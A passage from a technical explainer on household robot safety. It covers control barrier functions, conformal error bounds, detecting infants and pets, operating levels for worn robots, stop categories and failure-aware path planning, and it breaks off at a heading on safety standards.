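A control barrier function is a measure of distance from danger that a controller uses to correct any command that would bring the robot to an unsafe state. Engineers usually write it as h, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For the example robot, h could be the gap to the baby minus 10 cm that must always stay clear. The controller then accepts only commands that satisfy

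dh/dt ≥ −αh.

The safety margin may shrink no faster than α times its current size, where α is a set constant. If the baby is motionless and α is 1.2 per second, a robot with a margin of 40 cm may approach at up to 0.48 m/s. At 20 cm it may approach at up to 0.24 m/s, and at 5 cm at up to 0.06 m/s. The margin therefore shrinks more and more slowly and never reaches zero.

A small program called a safety filter takes the planner's command and sends the wheels the closest command that satisfies the condition. With a 20 cm margin, the filter reduces a 0.5 m/s command to 0.24 m/s and leaves a 0.1 m/s command unchanged. Because the filter corrects commands after the planner produces them, the planner can be a large neural network that nobody fully understands.

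The choice of α depends on the brakes, because a robot that follows the limit exactly slows down at a rate of α times its closing speed. For a robot approaching a motionless baby at 0.5 m/s, α can be as high as 2.0 with new brakes that provide 1.0 m/s², but only 1.2 with worn brakes that provide 0.6 m/s². If the worn robot kept its factory α of 2.0, the filter would command harder braking than the robot could achieve, and the robot would cross the boundary even though the software was working correctly.

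A baby crawling toward the worn robot doubles the closing speed to 1.0 m/s, so the robot's highest α falls to 0.6. The robot must then start slowing at a margin of 1.67 m and stop by 0.83 m. If the baby comes closer than that, the condition requires the robot to back away, which is acceptable only if it can detect what is behind it. A designer would again choose a slightly lower α, because these figures leave out reaction time.

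### Allowing for measurement error

The basic condition assumes that the robot's value of h is exact. Suppose a worn robot overestimates its distance from a motionless baby by 15 cm. The filter slows the robot smoothly, but towards the wrong point, and the robot touches the baby at about 0.06 m/s while still measuring a margin of 5 cm.

If the error in the measured margin can't exceed 15 cm, subtracting 15 cm ensures that the robot doesn't overestimate the margin. At a measured margin of 30 cm, this lowers the speed limit from 0.36 to 0.18 m/s. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) gives a general version that also accounts for how an error changes the effect of a command.

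Researchers tested a standard filter and a robust filter on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing machine that used a camera to estimate its position. The Segway drove at 1 m/s towards a line 2 m from its starting point, and the researchers set the error bound at 0.4 m. With the standard filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line, but the Segway itself crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both stayed behind the line.

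The experiment used a fixed boundary, which is easier to handle than a moving child. The robust filter's guarantee also depends on a correct error bound. The researchers checked theirs against wheel encoders and a motion-capture system, which a family does not have. If a knock shifts a lens and the error grows to 0.6 m, the guarantee no longer holds, and the filter cannot detect the change.

In *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) add a safety term to the condition so that it works without a known bound on the error. The robot stays within the original safe region when errors are small and may leave it when they are larger, but only by a limited amount that grows with the error. An engineer still needs a bound on the error to calculate how far outside the robot could go.

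In one of the paper's simulations, a robot had to stay within 1 m of a corridor's centre line while following a path that partly lay outside the corridor. With errors of up to 0.1 in each measured quantity, the ordinary filter let the robot leave the corridor, while the new one kept it inside. But at the strongest setting, with the same error, the robot stayed near the centre line and hardly followed its path.

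Stronger settings don't always make the robot safer. They can make the controller so sensitive that a tiny change in the measurement produces a large change in the command, which reduces the error it can tolerate. The proof that such a filter always exists assumes unlimited actuator strength. A worn brake limits that strength, so a designer would have to check separately that the robot can carry out the corrected commands.

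### Failed sensors and weak actuators

A sensor that has failed outright may be wrong by any amount, so no error bound helps. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults*, instead gave the controller a list of sensors that might fail. For each entry, the robot estimates its position without the suspect sensors. It then looks for a command that would be safe under every estimate.

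Sometimes the estimates disagree too much for any such command to exist. The robot then makes another estimate without either group of suspect sensors, and drops whichever original estimate is further from it. In a simulated drive with two position sensors for each direction, one of which could give false readings, a controller that ignored faults hit a pedestrian. A fault-tolerant controller avoided the pedestrian and stayed on the road.

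The method assumes that the list includes every fault that occurs and that the remaining sensors can still locate the robot. In a home, two cameras behind the same greasy window can fail together, which breaks both assumptions unless the designer has listed that joint failure and added a different kind of sensor. The simulation also placed the pedestrian at a known point, so it tested errors in the robot's own position but not failures to detect the person.

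*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş and van Wijk, 2026) is the closest work on weak actuators. The robot constantly predicts what would happen if it switched to a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a halt, and rejects any command that would make the backup unsafe. If the prediction assumed a new brake's strength, it would overestimate how well a worn brake could stop the robot. The controller therefore estimates the real strength while the robot is working, calculates how wrong the estimate could be, and tightens the safety condition on commands by that amount. Daş and van Wijk prove that this keeps the system safe within the limits of its actuators.

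If the example robot's braking deceleration were estimated at 0.6 m/s² with an error of at most 0.05, it would plan every stop using 0.55 m/s². The proof covers actuators whose behaviour fits a known equation with some unknown numbers. A uniformly weaker brake could fit such an equation, but a brake that grips normally until a drop of oil reaches the pad probably would not.

### Conformal prediction

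Most of these methods need an error bound. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can set one from past errors at a chosen coverage rate. A coverage rate of 90% means that at least 90% of future errors should be within the bound.

Suppose the robot has predicted 19 times where a person would be one second later, then measured where the person actually went. The errors in centimetres, in order of size, were

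2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 21.

For 90% coverage, the bound's place in the list of errors, sorted from smallest to largest, is 0.9 times one more than the number of errors. With 19 errors, this is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the bound is the 18th smallest error, 14 cm. If the next error comes from the same source as these 19, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the order, so the chance that it takes one of the first 18 is 18 ÷ 20, or 90%. The method's main advantage is that it works whatever the shape of the error distribution.

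The robot can then use 14 cm as the position error in the separation formula. But 90% coverage is a low standard near a baby, since one prediction in ten may be off by more than 14 cm. The robot needs at least 99 past errors for 99% coverage, and almost a million for a failure rate of one in a million. Conformal prediction is therefore good at describing ordinary errors but can't rule out rare, dangerous ones.

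Coverage is also an average over everyone the robot meets. If nine in ten encounters are with adults and the rest are with babies, the bound could cover 95% of errors for adults and only 45% for babies and still reach 90% overall. A designer can avoid this by calculating a separate bound for babies, which requires recordings of babies.

### How wear breaks the guarantee

The method assumes that future errors will be like past ones, but wear changes them. If the lens hazes over and every error doubles, the 14 cm bound covers only the errors that used to be 7 cm or less, which is 11 of the 19, or 58%. The robot still reports it as a 90% bound, and the old data can't reveal the change.

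The robot's own behaviour can also break the assumption. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) explains that people adjust their movements when a robot approaches, so a new plan by the robot changes how they move and makes a bound calculated beforehand less reliable. Its method simulates how people would respond to each new plan and recalculates the bound. That would be hard to do for a cat, which might react differently to the robot from one day to the next.

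Adaptive methods update the bound as new errors arrive. A simple rule for 90% coverage is to add 4.5 cm after each error that exceeds the bound and subtract 0.5 cm after each one that does not. The bound stays steady only if nine errors fall within it for every one that exceeds it. If the errors double in size, more of them exceed the bound, and it rises until only one in ten does again.

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, use a more elaborate version for robots moving through crowds. It keeps a separate bound for each step into the future and raises a bound faster if misses have been piling up. They prove a limit on how often, in the long run, the robot comes closer to a person than the required clearance. The limit is the sum of four things:

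- the chosen miss rate
- an allowance that shrinks over time
- the share of moments when the robot failed to track a relevant person
- the share of moments when no available movement passed the safety check

If the chosen miss rate is 10%, the robot overlooks someone 3% of the time, and it has no approved movement 2% of the time, the limit is 15% plus the allowance. The allowance shrinks so slowly that, with one of the method's tuning constants set to 1, it would still be about 11 percentage points after a million steps. A smaller constant reduces the allowance but makes the robot treat its error as unlimited after fewer misses, and when that happens no movement passes the check.

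Adaptation only partly restores the guarantee. The robot learns from misses, and it may run into somebody during one. Under the simple rule, it takes at least four misses for the bound to rise from 14 to 28 cm. A guarantee on the long-run average also allows a bad week after a knock to the camera, as long as enough good weeks follow.

A steady sensor error is harder still to correct this way. The robot checks its prediction of the baby's position against its own later measurement. If a shifted lens places her 15 cm too far away both times, the prediction and measurement agree and the bound stays small. Adaptive methods can correct for people who move unpredictably, or for a camera that has become noisier, but not for one that is consistently wrong. To correct a consistent error, the robot needs an independent reference, such as a printed pattern at a known distance from its dock.

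### Detecting babies, people on the floor and animals

All these calculations assume that the robot has already detected someone. Published figures on how often household robots miss a crawling baby, an adult lying on the floor or a sleeping dog are hard to find, and tests with dirty or scratched lenses are even harder to find. The best evidence, which comes from related problems, is not reassuring.

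The most direct evidence on small animals comes from the hedgehog tests, in which nearly every robot lawn mower had to touch the carcass to detect it. An indoor robot with a good camera should do better, but the tests show that a machine can be sold even if it can't detect a small animal on the ground without touching it.

The nearest evidence on dirty lenses comes from research on degraded road images, in which detectors missed more pedestrians as image quality fell. A baby on her stomach looks very different from a person walking and is probably rarer in training images, which would make her easier to miss even through a clean lens.

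Missed detections lengthen the reaction time before they cause a complete failure. Suppose the camera takes 10 images a second and the robot must detect a person in two images in a row before it brakes. If it detects her in 95% of images, getting two in a row takes 0.22 seconds on average. If a greasy lens cuts the rate to 60%, the average rises to 0.44 seconds, and about 5% of the time it takes more than a second. If the robot and a baby are approaching each other at a combined 1 m/s, they get a metre closer in that second, which is almost all of the worn robot's gap.

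The calculation assumes that each image gives the robot an independent chance of detection, which is optimistic. If the robot misses a baby because her pyjamas match the rug, it will probably miss her in the next image too. More images then help very little, but adding a different kind of sensor, such as a rangefinder near the floor, may help a lot.

The camera's height also creates a blind spot close to the robot. If the camera is 1.2 m above the floor and the lowest part of its view points 45 degrees downwards, it can't see the floor within 1.2 m of the robot. A baby whose back is 30 cm high drops out of view at 0.9 m, which is already inside the 1.08 m gap the worn robot needs. The robot must assume that a baby who has left its view is still there until another sensor shows that the space is empty.

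A maker could measure these detection rates with dummies. To show with 95% confidence that the robot misses fewer than 1% of crawling babies, the maker would need 299 independent trials with no misses. Testing each of three kinds of bystander under each of three lens conditions would take about 2,700 trials, which is a lot of work but feasible in a laboratory.

### When to treat an unidentified object as an infant

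A robot will often detect something on the floor and have to choose a speed before it can identify what is there. A heap of laundry, for example, may include a blanket with a baby under it.

Let p be the probability that the object is an infant, C the cost of slowing down and H the harm that slowing down would avoid if it is one. Slowing down always costs C and avoids an average harm of p × H. It is therefore worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, or

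p > C ÷ H.

Suppose the example robot passes the object at 0.1 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s for 2 m. This takes 20 seconds instead of 4, so C is 16 seconds. If the object is an infant, suppose slowing down lowers the chance of an injury by one percentage point, and the family would accept 1,000 hours of delay to prevent such an injury. Then H is 10 hours, or 36,000 seconds, and the threshold is 16 ÷ 36,000, about 1 in 2,250. The robot should slow down even if it is 99.9% sure that the object is laundry, because the remaining 1 in 1,000 chance that it is an infant is above the threshold.

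The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. If H were ten times smaller, the threshold would be 1 in 225, and the robot should still slow down at 99% certainty. A designer has to choose some threshold, and any threshold implies some exchange between a child's injury and hours of delay, even though some people will object to measuring one in terms of the other.

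Nguyen and colleagues use similar reasoning to plan movements. Their planner scores each path by adding a penalty for movement to the probability of harm times its severity, so it will choose a longer path to avoid carrying hot soup past a person. This method assumes that the robot has already identified each object. The rule for unidentified objects extends the idea to the remaining cases.

The hardest part is estimating p. A neural network that outputs a 0.01% chance of a baby may be badly overconfident, and dirt on the lens can make the overconfidence worse. Checking such a small probability would require tens of thousands of examples. A simpler policy is to treat anything roughly the size of an infant as one unless two different kinds of sensor indicate otherwise. The robot could also pause and look from another angle, which may take only a few seconds.

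A robot should not lower p much just because no baby lives in the home, since grandchildren visit and a cat under a blanket deserves the same care. It can reasonably lower p for an object it put down itself a minute ago, such as a basket, if nothing could have climbed in since.

### Whether caution makes the robot useless

A robot this careful may be unable to finish its chores. Each allowance enlarges the area around a person that the robot must not enter, and in a narrow hallway these areas may leave it no path. Guo and colleagues note that if a planner treats large error bounds as strict limits, its calculation may have no solution. In the corridor simulation, the robot had an open path but hardly used it.

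A robot can avoid some of this by separating planning from checking. In *CoCoNav*, the planner avoids the error bounds where possible but isn't required to, so it always produces a plan. A separate check then approves the plan only if it keeps the full clearance. If it doesn't, the robot tries a short list of alternatives, such as waiting, slowing down or turning while braking. If none of these passes, it brakes and records that it had no approved movement. Guo and colleagues report that the method balanced avoiding collisions, finishing tasks and moving efficiently well compared with other methods, both in simulations and on a four-legged robot.

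Slowing down delays chores less than the objection suggests, because the robot needs to do it only when someone may be near. Suppose it drives for two hours a day and a baby or pet is close for a fifth of that time. Driving near them would take 50 minutes at 0.24 m/s instead of 24 minutes at 0.5 m/s, adding 26 minutes to the chores. Slowing for 40 unidentified objects a day, at 16 seconds each, adds about 11 more. The delay is a nuisance, but the chores still get done, and the robot can do some of them while the baby naps in another room.

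A small detour can also greatly reduce harm. Nguyen and colleagues simulated four paths for an arm that might drop the object it was carrying. One path took only 6% more movement than the shortest and cut the average harm score from 5.6 to 0.4. The safest path took 53% more movement than the shortest and had a score of 0.27. Each path had 60 runs with a 25% chance of a drop, so the scores are based on about 15 drops per path and could easily change with more runs. Their model had also predicted a much smaller difference between the paths, which suggests that its harm estimates need to be improved.

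The objection is strongest for a badly worn robot in a small home. Once its reaction time and position error alone require more space than the hallway has, the robot can't safely pass a crawling baby at any speed and has to wait for her to leave. Better software can't do much about that. A new brake pad would shorten the example robot's gap by 25 cm and a recalibrated camera would shorten it by another 10 cm, so at that point repairing the robot helps more than making it more cautious.

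## Deciding what a worn robot may still do and how it should stop

Until it is repaired or recalibrated, a worn robot can compensate for the wear or do less. It can compensate for a weak elbow by moving its shoulder more. To do less, it can drive more slowly, lift lighter loads or stay out of some rooms. Compensating lets the robot get more housework done, but doing less gives it fewer chances to hurt someone. If neither is enough, the robot has to stop, and stopping the wrong way can also injure someone.

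### Compensating for weak joints

The controller that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 represents each joint's remaining strength as a health value between 0 and 1. A joint with a health value of 0.6 delivers 6 N·m when the software commands 10 N·m.

A neural network called HealthNet estimates the health of every joint by comparing the robot's last ten commands with the measurements that followed. Another network, the policy, uses these estimates and the current measurements to choose the next command. Both networks learn in simulation, where the researchers weaken joints at random and can correct HealthNet's estimates with the true values, which are unknown on a robot in use.

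The researchers tested the controller on four simulated robots: a simple two-legged figure called Walker, the four-legged Go2, the two-legged Cassie and a Panda arm with seven joints. They weakened up to four joints on the arm and up to eight on Go2 and Cassie, leaving each weakened joint with 70%, 50%, 30% or none of its strength. They compared the controller with an ordinary one and with one trained on the same weakened joints but given no health estimates. In the table, the arm's results are success rates and the other robots' results are walking scores.

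| Task | Ordinary controller | Practice on weak joints only | With health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm: stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Arm: opening a drawer | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |
| Arm: picking up an object | 40.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% |
| Walker: walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Go2: flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Cassie: flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |

Practice alone helped much less than practice with health estimates. Identifying the weak joint also mattered. When the researchers replaced the separate joint values with one overall health value, performance fell to 82% of the full controller's.

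The largest gain, 928%, came when Cassie had six to eight weak joints, but the percentage is that high only because the ordinary controller scored so little (3.94, compared with 40.50 for the new one). On the arm, the new controller beat the ordinary one in 82% of test conditions and did the same or worse in the rest, and a family can't tell which of those conditions its own robot is in.

### Why higher scores don't show that bystanders are safer

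None of these tasks involved a bystander, and the scores don't measure how hard the robot hit anything. A policy that swings the shoulder faster to make up for a weak wrist could open more drawers but also hit a child harder. The improved arm still failed to stack the cubes in 73% of attempts, and the success rate doesn't show whether a cube slid off or the arm crashed into the table.

Compensation also keeps a worn robot in service for longer, which can raise the total chance of an injury even when each task is safer. Suppose a weak arm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hurting someone in each task, and it fails so often that the family sends it for repair after 50 tasks. The total chance of an injury is about 0.5%. If compensation halves the risk per task but lets the robot work well enough to go 2,000 tasks without a repair, the total chance rises to about 10%.

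The health values describe only weak actuators. Zhang and colleagues leave real hardware, locked joints, slow responses and combined sensor faults to future work. An arm with seven joints can often reach the same cup in several ways, so it can shift work away from a weak joint. The example robot has no other bumper to use if its bumper jams.

The same health estimates could be more useful for deciding what the robot should stop doing. Suppose the example robot's shoulder motor can supply 45 N·m when new. Supporting the empty arm takes 12 N·m, and each kilogram held at the end of the 0.7 m arm takes another 6.9 N·m.

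| Shoulder health | Torque available | Heaviest load at full reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 45 N·m | 4.8 kg |
| 0.7 | 31.5 N·m | 2.8 kg |
| 0.5 | 22.5 N·m | 1.5 kg |
| 0.3 | 13.5 N·m | 0.2 kg |

If the robot estimates its shoulder's health at 0.5 when the true value is 0.4, it may try to hold 1.5 kg when the shoulder can support only 0.9 kg. HealthNet's training penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, even though an overestimate can make the robot drop the pan while an underestimate only makes it too cautious. A designer should therefore subtract the largest likely error from the estimate before calculating the limit.

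It seems reasonable to let the robot compensate for wear in parts used only for chores, as long as it reports the wear. When wear affects stopping, detecting people or limiting force, the designer should also restrict what the robot may do. The restriction should depend on the measured wear, not on how many chores the robot still completes.

### Operating levels for the example robot

An operating level defines what the robot is permitted to do. The levels form a fixed series from full service to shutdown, and the robot moves through them as its condition worsens. The levels below are illustrative and their thresholds are invented, so a maker would have to set real ones by testing. The "gap" is the protective separation distance the robot would need from a crawling baby when the robot is moving at cruising speed. This distance is 0.63 m for a new robot. If several triggers apply, the robot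 takes the lowest of their levels.

| Level | Trigger | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|
| Full service | Gap up to 0.75 m and shoulder health of at least 0.8 | All its normal chores |
| Slower, with light loads | Gap of 0.75 to 1.00 m, or shoulder health of 0.5 to 0.8 | Drive at up to 0.3 m/s and carry up to 1 kg, with no hot liquids |
| No work near vulnerable bystanders | Gap of 1.00 to 1.30 m, or shoulder health of 0.3 to 0.5 | Drive at up to 0.3 m/s with an empty gripper, in rooms without infants, frail people or pets |
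| Return to dock | Gap over 1.30 m, shoulder health below 0.3, or a failed camera or bumper test | Drive to the dock at 0.1 m/s with its arm folded, then stay there |
| Stop | Camera and bumper both fail, or the wheel brake doesn't hold | Stay where it is and call for help |

Using the gap as a trigger catches mild faults that are dangerous in combination. The robot needs a gap of 0.88 m if only its brake is weak and 0.83 m if only its camera is dusty. Either fault alone puts it on the second level, where its lower speed brings the gap back below 0.63 m. With both faults it needs 1.08 m, so it is no longer allowed to work near the baby.

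These levels add to the robot's ordinary protection. Even in full service, the robot stops when someone comes too close, and it keeps to about 0.1 m/s within reach of a small child.

The third level works only if the robot can detect who is in the room. A robot with a failing camera might stop detecting a baby who is still there and act as if she had left. The example robot therefore goes straight to its dock when its camera test fails.

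The trip to the dock also carries some risk. An 8 m trip at 0.1 m/s takes 80 seconds, during which the robot depends on its remaining sensors. If neither its camera nor its bumper works, it should stay where it is, even in the middle of the hallway.

Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* describes a one-armed, wheeled research robot that already limits fast driving when its arm is high, because it topples more easily in that position. The same mechanism could also respond to wear.

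### Changing levels

Measurements vary from day to day, so a robot near a threshold could keep switching levels. Suppose the example robot calculates gaps of 0.74, 0.76, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.73 m on five successive days. With a single threshold at 0.75 m, it would change level four times, and the family would see it drive fast one day and slowly the next for no visible reason.

A better rule would require more evidence to restore a permission than to remove it. The robot could slow down after any result above 0.75 m and return to full speed only after seven daily results in a row below 0.70 m. In the example, it would slow down once and stay slow. A wet floor could slow the family's chores for a week, but that seems acceptable if it keeps a robot with a bad brake from moving fast.

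Worn parts don't recover by themselves, so the robot should distrust an unexplained improvement. Friction in a stiff elbow may fall just because the heating came on. Before a robot on any of the three lowest levels regains a permission, the improvement should have a known cause, such as a new brake pad or a clean lens, and the robot should pass a test of the whole function. After getting a new brake pad, for example, it should make several full stops from cruising speed with nobody nearby.

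Restarting the robot should not reset its level. The University of Illinois' *Robotics Safety* guidance requires designs that prevent a robot from restarting automatically after a power cut. A household robot should also store its level in memory that survives the cut. Otherwise, an owner could clear a brake warning by switching the robot off and on.

On Stretch 4, a user can pause the main joints by tapping a button on the robot's head and allow motion again by holding the button down for more than two seconds. This is convenient in a laboratory where an experienced researcher is watching, but it would be a poor way to restore full service in a home, because someone can hold down the button without having repaired the robot.

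### How a stop can hurt someone

A safe state is the condition the robot enters after a fault so that it poses an acceptably low risk. Cutting the power may not be safe, because an arm without a brake falls when it loses power. Robotics Center's *Safety Guidelines* warn users of the SO-101, a low-cost arm, to support it before they unplug its power supply. Stopping its control program from the keyboard also makes the arm go limp.

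A child sitting beneath the example robot's arm would be safer if the motors stayed on than if they shut off and let the arm fall. If the 0.7 m arm has its weight spread evenly along its length and falls from horizontal without friction, its end will be moving at about 3.2 m/s after swinging down 30 degrees, which is more than six times the robot's cruising speed.

A legged robot needs power to stay upright. If a 60 kg humanoid collapses and its centre of mass drops by 0.7 m, it releases about 410 joules, compared with about 157 joules when the example robot tips over. Suddenly cutting a humanoid's power because of a small wrist fault can therefore make it fall onto someone nearby.

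Someone may also be leaning on the robot. If an older man puts 100 N of his weight on the end of the example robot's arm, he loads its shoulder with 70 N·m. The motor can supply only 45 N·m even when new, so the arm gives way under him. If he is steadying himself on the base instead, the robot could make him fall by backing away to restore its normal distance. It should lock its wheels until he lets go.

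A robot should not stay put if a cat's paw is under one of its wheels. Each wheel presses down with about 98 N, and the locked brakes keep the wheel on the paw. Dragging the robot away would take about 196 N, which may be too much for a frail owner. The robot could roll back a few centimetres the way it came, if its sensors show that the space behind it is clear. It also needs a release lever that a person can reach, in case a fault has disabled its motors.

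A strong arm brake creates the same conflict. Suppose the shoulder brake holds 40 N·m, enough to support a 3 kg pan, and the arm comes down on a child's hand. Lifting the arm against both the brake and the arm's weight takes (40 N·m + 12 N·m) ÷ 0.7 m = 74 N at the end of the arm. An adult can usually manage that, but another child may not. The University of Illinois guidance recommends joints that people can move without power where possible, and Hello Robot designed Stretch 4's main joints this way.

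### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop. The table combines the definitions in Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* with suggested uses for the example robot.

| Category | What happens | When it suits the example robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | The controller may be faulty |
| 1 | The motors bring the robot to a halt, then the power goes off | Most other serious faults, while the motors still respond |
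| 2 | The motors bring the robot to a halt and stay on | A baby crawls into its path |

In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on that path as it slows down, according to the *Glossary* of Universal Robots, a maker of robot arms. The difference matters if the path curves around a baby's head. But staying on the path requires a working controller, and Universal Robots uses a category 0 stop when the safety-related part of the controller has a fault.

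According to a manual from the motor maker JVL that quotes the standard, an emergency stop button must trigger a category 0 or category 1 stop, and a risk assessment determines which. The emergency stop also overrides every other function. The designer of a household robot should probably choose category 1 if the arm or the whole robot could fall, and add a time limit in case the controlled stop fails. The worn example robot takes 0.83 seconds to brake from cruising speed, so its safety circuit could cut the power if it is still moving after one second.

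In a category 0 stop, the brakes alone must stop the robot. In a category 1 stop, the motors can help slow the wheels, so the pads may only have to hold a robot that is already still. A worn pad can therefore go unnoticed for hundreds of category 1 stops and then slip in the first category 0 stop. The dock test needs to check the brakes without help from the motors.

### Lowering the arm or the whole robot

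Spring brakes, which engage when the power fails, keep a robot's arm from dropping suddenly but may leave it hanging over someone. Some robots lower the arm slowly instead. Hello Robot's *Stretch 3 Hardware Guide* describes a brake that engages when the lift motor loses power and lets the arm sink gradually. The arm takes about two minutes to sink from the top of the lift to the base. After about three minutes, the brake releases and a person can move the arm freely.

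Those two minutes give an adult plenty of time to move, but a baby lying beneath the arm can't get out of the way. With the brake released, an arm resting on a chair could also drop when someone pulls the chair away. Hello Robot hasn't certified Stretch 3 for use in homes. For the example robot, a slow descent would be a good default if the sensors show that the space below is empty. Otherwise, the brake should hold.

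In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid designed to work near people without the physical barriers that the company's previous models required. The robot may stop or sit to avoid a collision, and it uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes around a corner.

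Kneeling makes sense because a lower robot has less far to fall. If kneeling lowers the centre of mass of a 60 kg humanoid by 0.4 m, a later collapse releases about 180 joules instead of 410. The robot can then switch off its motors more safely. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility had already given Digit a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors on while the robot slows down.

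A promotional video is weak evidence that a humanoid can reliably kneel under control, and it doesn't show whether one with worn legs could. The robot needs working knees, enough battery charge and a moment's warning, and any of these may be missing when something breaks. In a home, its knees could also land on a cat. Agility's robots have run for more than 65,000 hours, but earlier Digits worked behind barriers, so the total is little evidence of how they behave near people.

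Agility's Digit 5, due to ship in 2027, will also work with a pendant that lets a human manager stop it instantly (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*). Warehouse managers can carry the pendant, but nobody could press the button if a baby were alone with a robot in a living room. In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics writes that homes will need far more advanced safety technology than its first industrial sites, and more evidence that the technology works.

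### Planning for failures that give no warning

Operating levels depend on a warning, and a gear that strips in the middle of an ordinary afternoon may not give one. The robot can still choose movements that would do little harm if something broke. The method that Nguyen and colleagues published in August 2026 scores each possible path by adding up, at every step,

movement cost + w × (probability of harm if a failure happens now × severity).

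The planner calculates the product in brackets for each thing that could do harm (the robot's body, whatever it is carrying and any contents, such as soup) and each person or object nearby, then adds the results. The weight w sets how much extra movement the robot will make to reduce the harm. The planner picks the path with the lowest total.

The method estimates the probability of harm from a top-down view of the scene, with a box drawn around each object. Suppose the robot is carrying a pan over a baby. The pan's box is 400 cm², the baby's is 1,800 cm², and they overlap by 200 cm², which is half of the pan's box and 11% of the baby's. The method uses the larger figure, so the estimated probability is 50%. With a severity of 10, this step adds 5w to the score.

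The researchers also built a simulator, FailBench, to study what robots hit when they fail. It lists 19 types of failure in actuators, sensors, grippers and power supplies, such as a loose joint, a drifting sensor or a sudden loss of power. A researcher can start a failure at any point in a movement and choose one of four levels of severity. The simulator then changes hardware properties, such as motor strength, and records where contacts occur and how forceful they are.

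The published test used only one of these failures, a dropped object. A simulated Panda arm moved an object from one table to another along four different paths. Nearby objects had a severity of either 10 or 2. The researchers set w to 1 and ran each path 60 times, with a 25% chance that the arm would drop the object at a random moment.

| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Total score | Harm in simulation |
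|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The method correctly ranked path 4 as the safest and path 2 as the most harmful, but it reversed the middle two. It predicted slightly less harm on path 1 than on path 3, yet path 1 caused over eight times as much in simulation. Nguyen and colleagues consider the results broadly in line with the predictions and see the differences as a reason to improve the probability model.

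The total score is more worrying than the ranking, because the planner would choose path 2, which did the most harm. A small increase in w would prevent this. The planner would switch to path 3 if w were above about 1.2, and to path 4 if it were above about 4.7. A designer who doesn't know the right value of w could therefore get either a very safe path or the worst of the four from the same predictions.

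One possible reason for the errors is that the method assumes objects fall straight down. A pan that slips from a hand 0.9 m above the floor takes 0.43 seconds to land. If the hand was moving at 0.5 m/s, the pan lands about 21 cm further along, and it may also bounce or roll. Path 2 averaged 5.6 over 60 runs with about 15 drops, or about 22 per drop. That exceeds the maximum severity of 10, so a single drop was probably counted more than once.

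The test included few drops and no people, animals or falling arms. It is best taken as a demonstration that the path matters, since the worst path caused about 20 times as much harm as the safest.

### Adding the chance of failure

Nguyen and colleagues deliberately left the likelihood of a failure out of the formula, because they assume that some failures are inevitable and that the robot can't detect them in advance. As a result, the planner would give a worn gripper and a new one the same path, even though the worn one is more likely to drop a pan.

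The simplest fix is to multiply the harm by the probability of a failure. If that probability is the same at every step, this has the same effect as changing w. For the four paths in the table, for example, a designer could set w to 1,000 and multiply it by the chance of a drop.

| Gripper | Chance of a drop | Effective w | Chosen path |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 2 |
| Slightly worn | 1 in 500 | 2 | 3 |
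| Badly worn | 1 in 100 | 10 | 4 |

The robot would then take longer detours as its gripper wore out, without anyone rewriting the planner. This would usefully link its health estimates to its movements, but its choice of path 2 with a new gripper again shows how much its behavior depends on good predictions of harm.

In practice, the probability of failure would vary along the path. A weak shoulder is more likely to give way at full reach than with the arm folded, and a weak grip is more likely to slip when the hand speeds up. The planner would need a separate probability for each type of failure, based on the load, posture and measured wear. It could leave out failures that the robot would detect in time to stop safely.

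A longer path also gives the gripper more time to fail. Path 4 involves 53% more movement than path 2. If a drop were equally likely in every second and the arm moved at the same speed, a 25% chance of a drop on path 2 would mean about 26% on path 3 and 36% on path 4. Adjusting the simulated harm for these chances gives 0.42 for path 3 and 0.38 for path 4, so most of path 4's advantage over path 3 disappears.

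A maker could measure some of these probabilities in a laboratory. If a worn gripper carries a pan 3,000 times without dropping it, the maker can be 95% confident that the chance of a drop is below 1 in 1,000. Testing five stages of wear with three loads would take 45,000 carries, or about 125 hours at ten seconds each. That is a modest amount of testing for a company selling thousands of robots. However, the results would cover only the surfaces and kinds of wear tested, and a pan handle covered in cooking oil might slip far more often.

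Sudden failures are harder to plan for because the robot has no measurement that predicts them. For a gear that strips without warning, the planner could use only the average failure rate for gears of the same age and workload. To calculate that rate, makers would have to collect failure records from robots in homes, and few such records exist.

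## Applying safety standards and product law

Standards and laws limit a maker's freedom to skip safety measures such as careful operating levels and a weekly brake test. Standards are technical documents written by committees of companies, laboratories and national bodies, and following them is usually voluntary. Laws are binding, but they tend to set a broad aim, such as safety throughout a machine's life, and leave the numbers to standards.

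### ISO 13482 and durability

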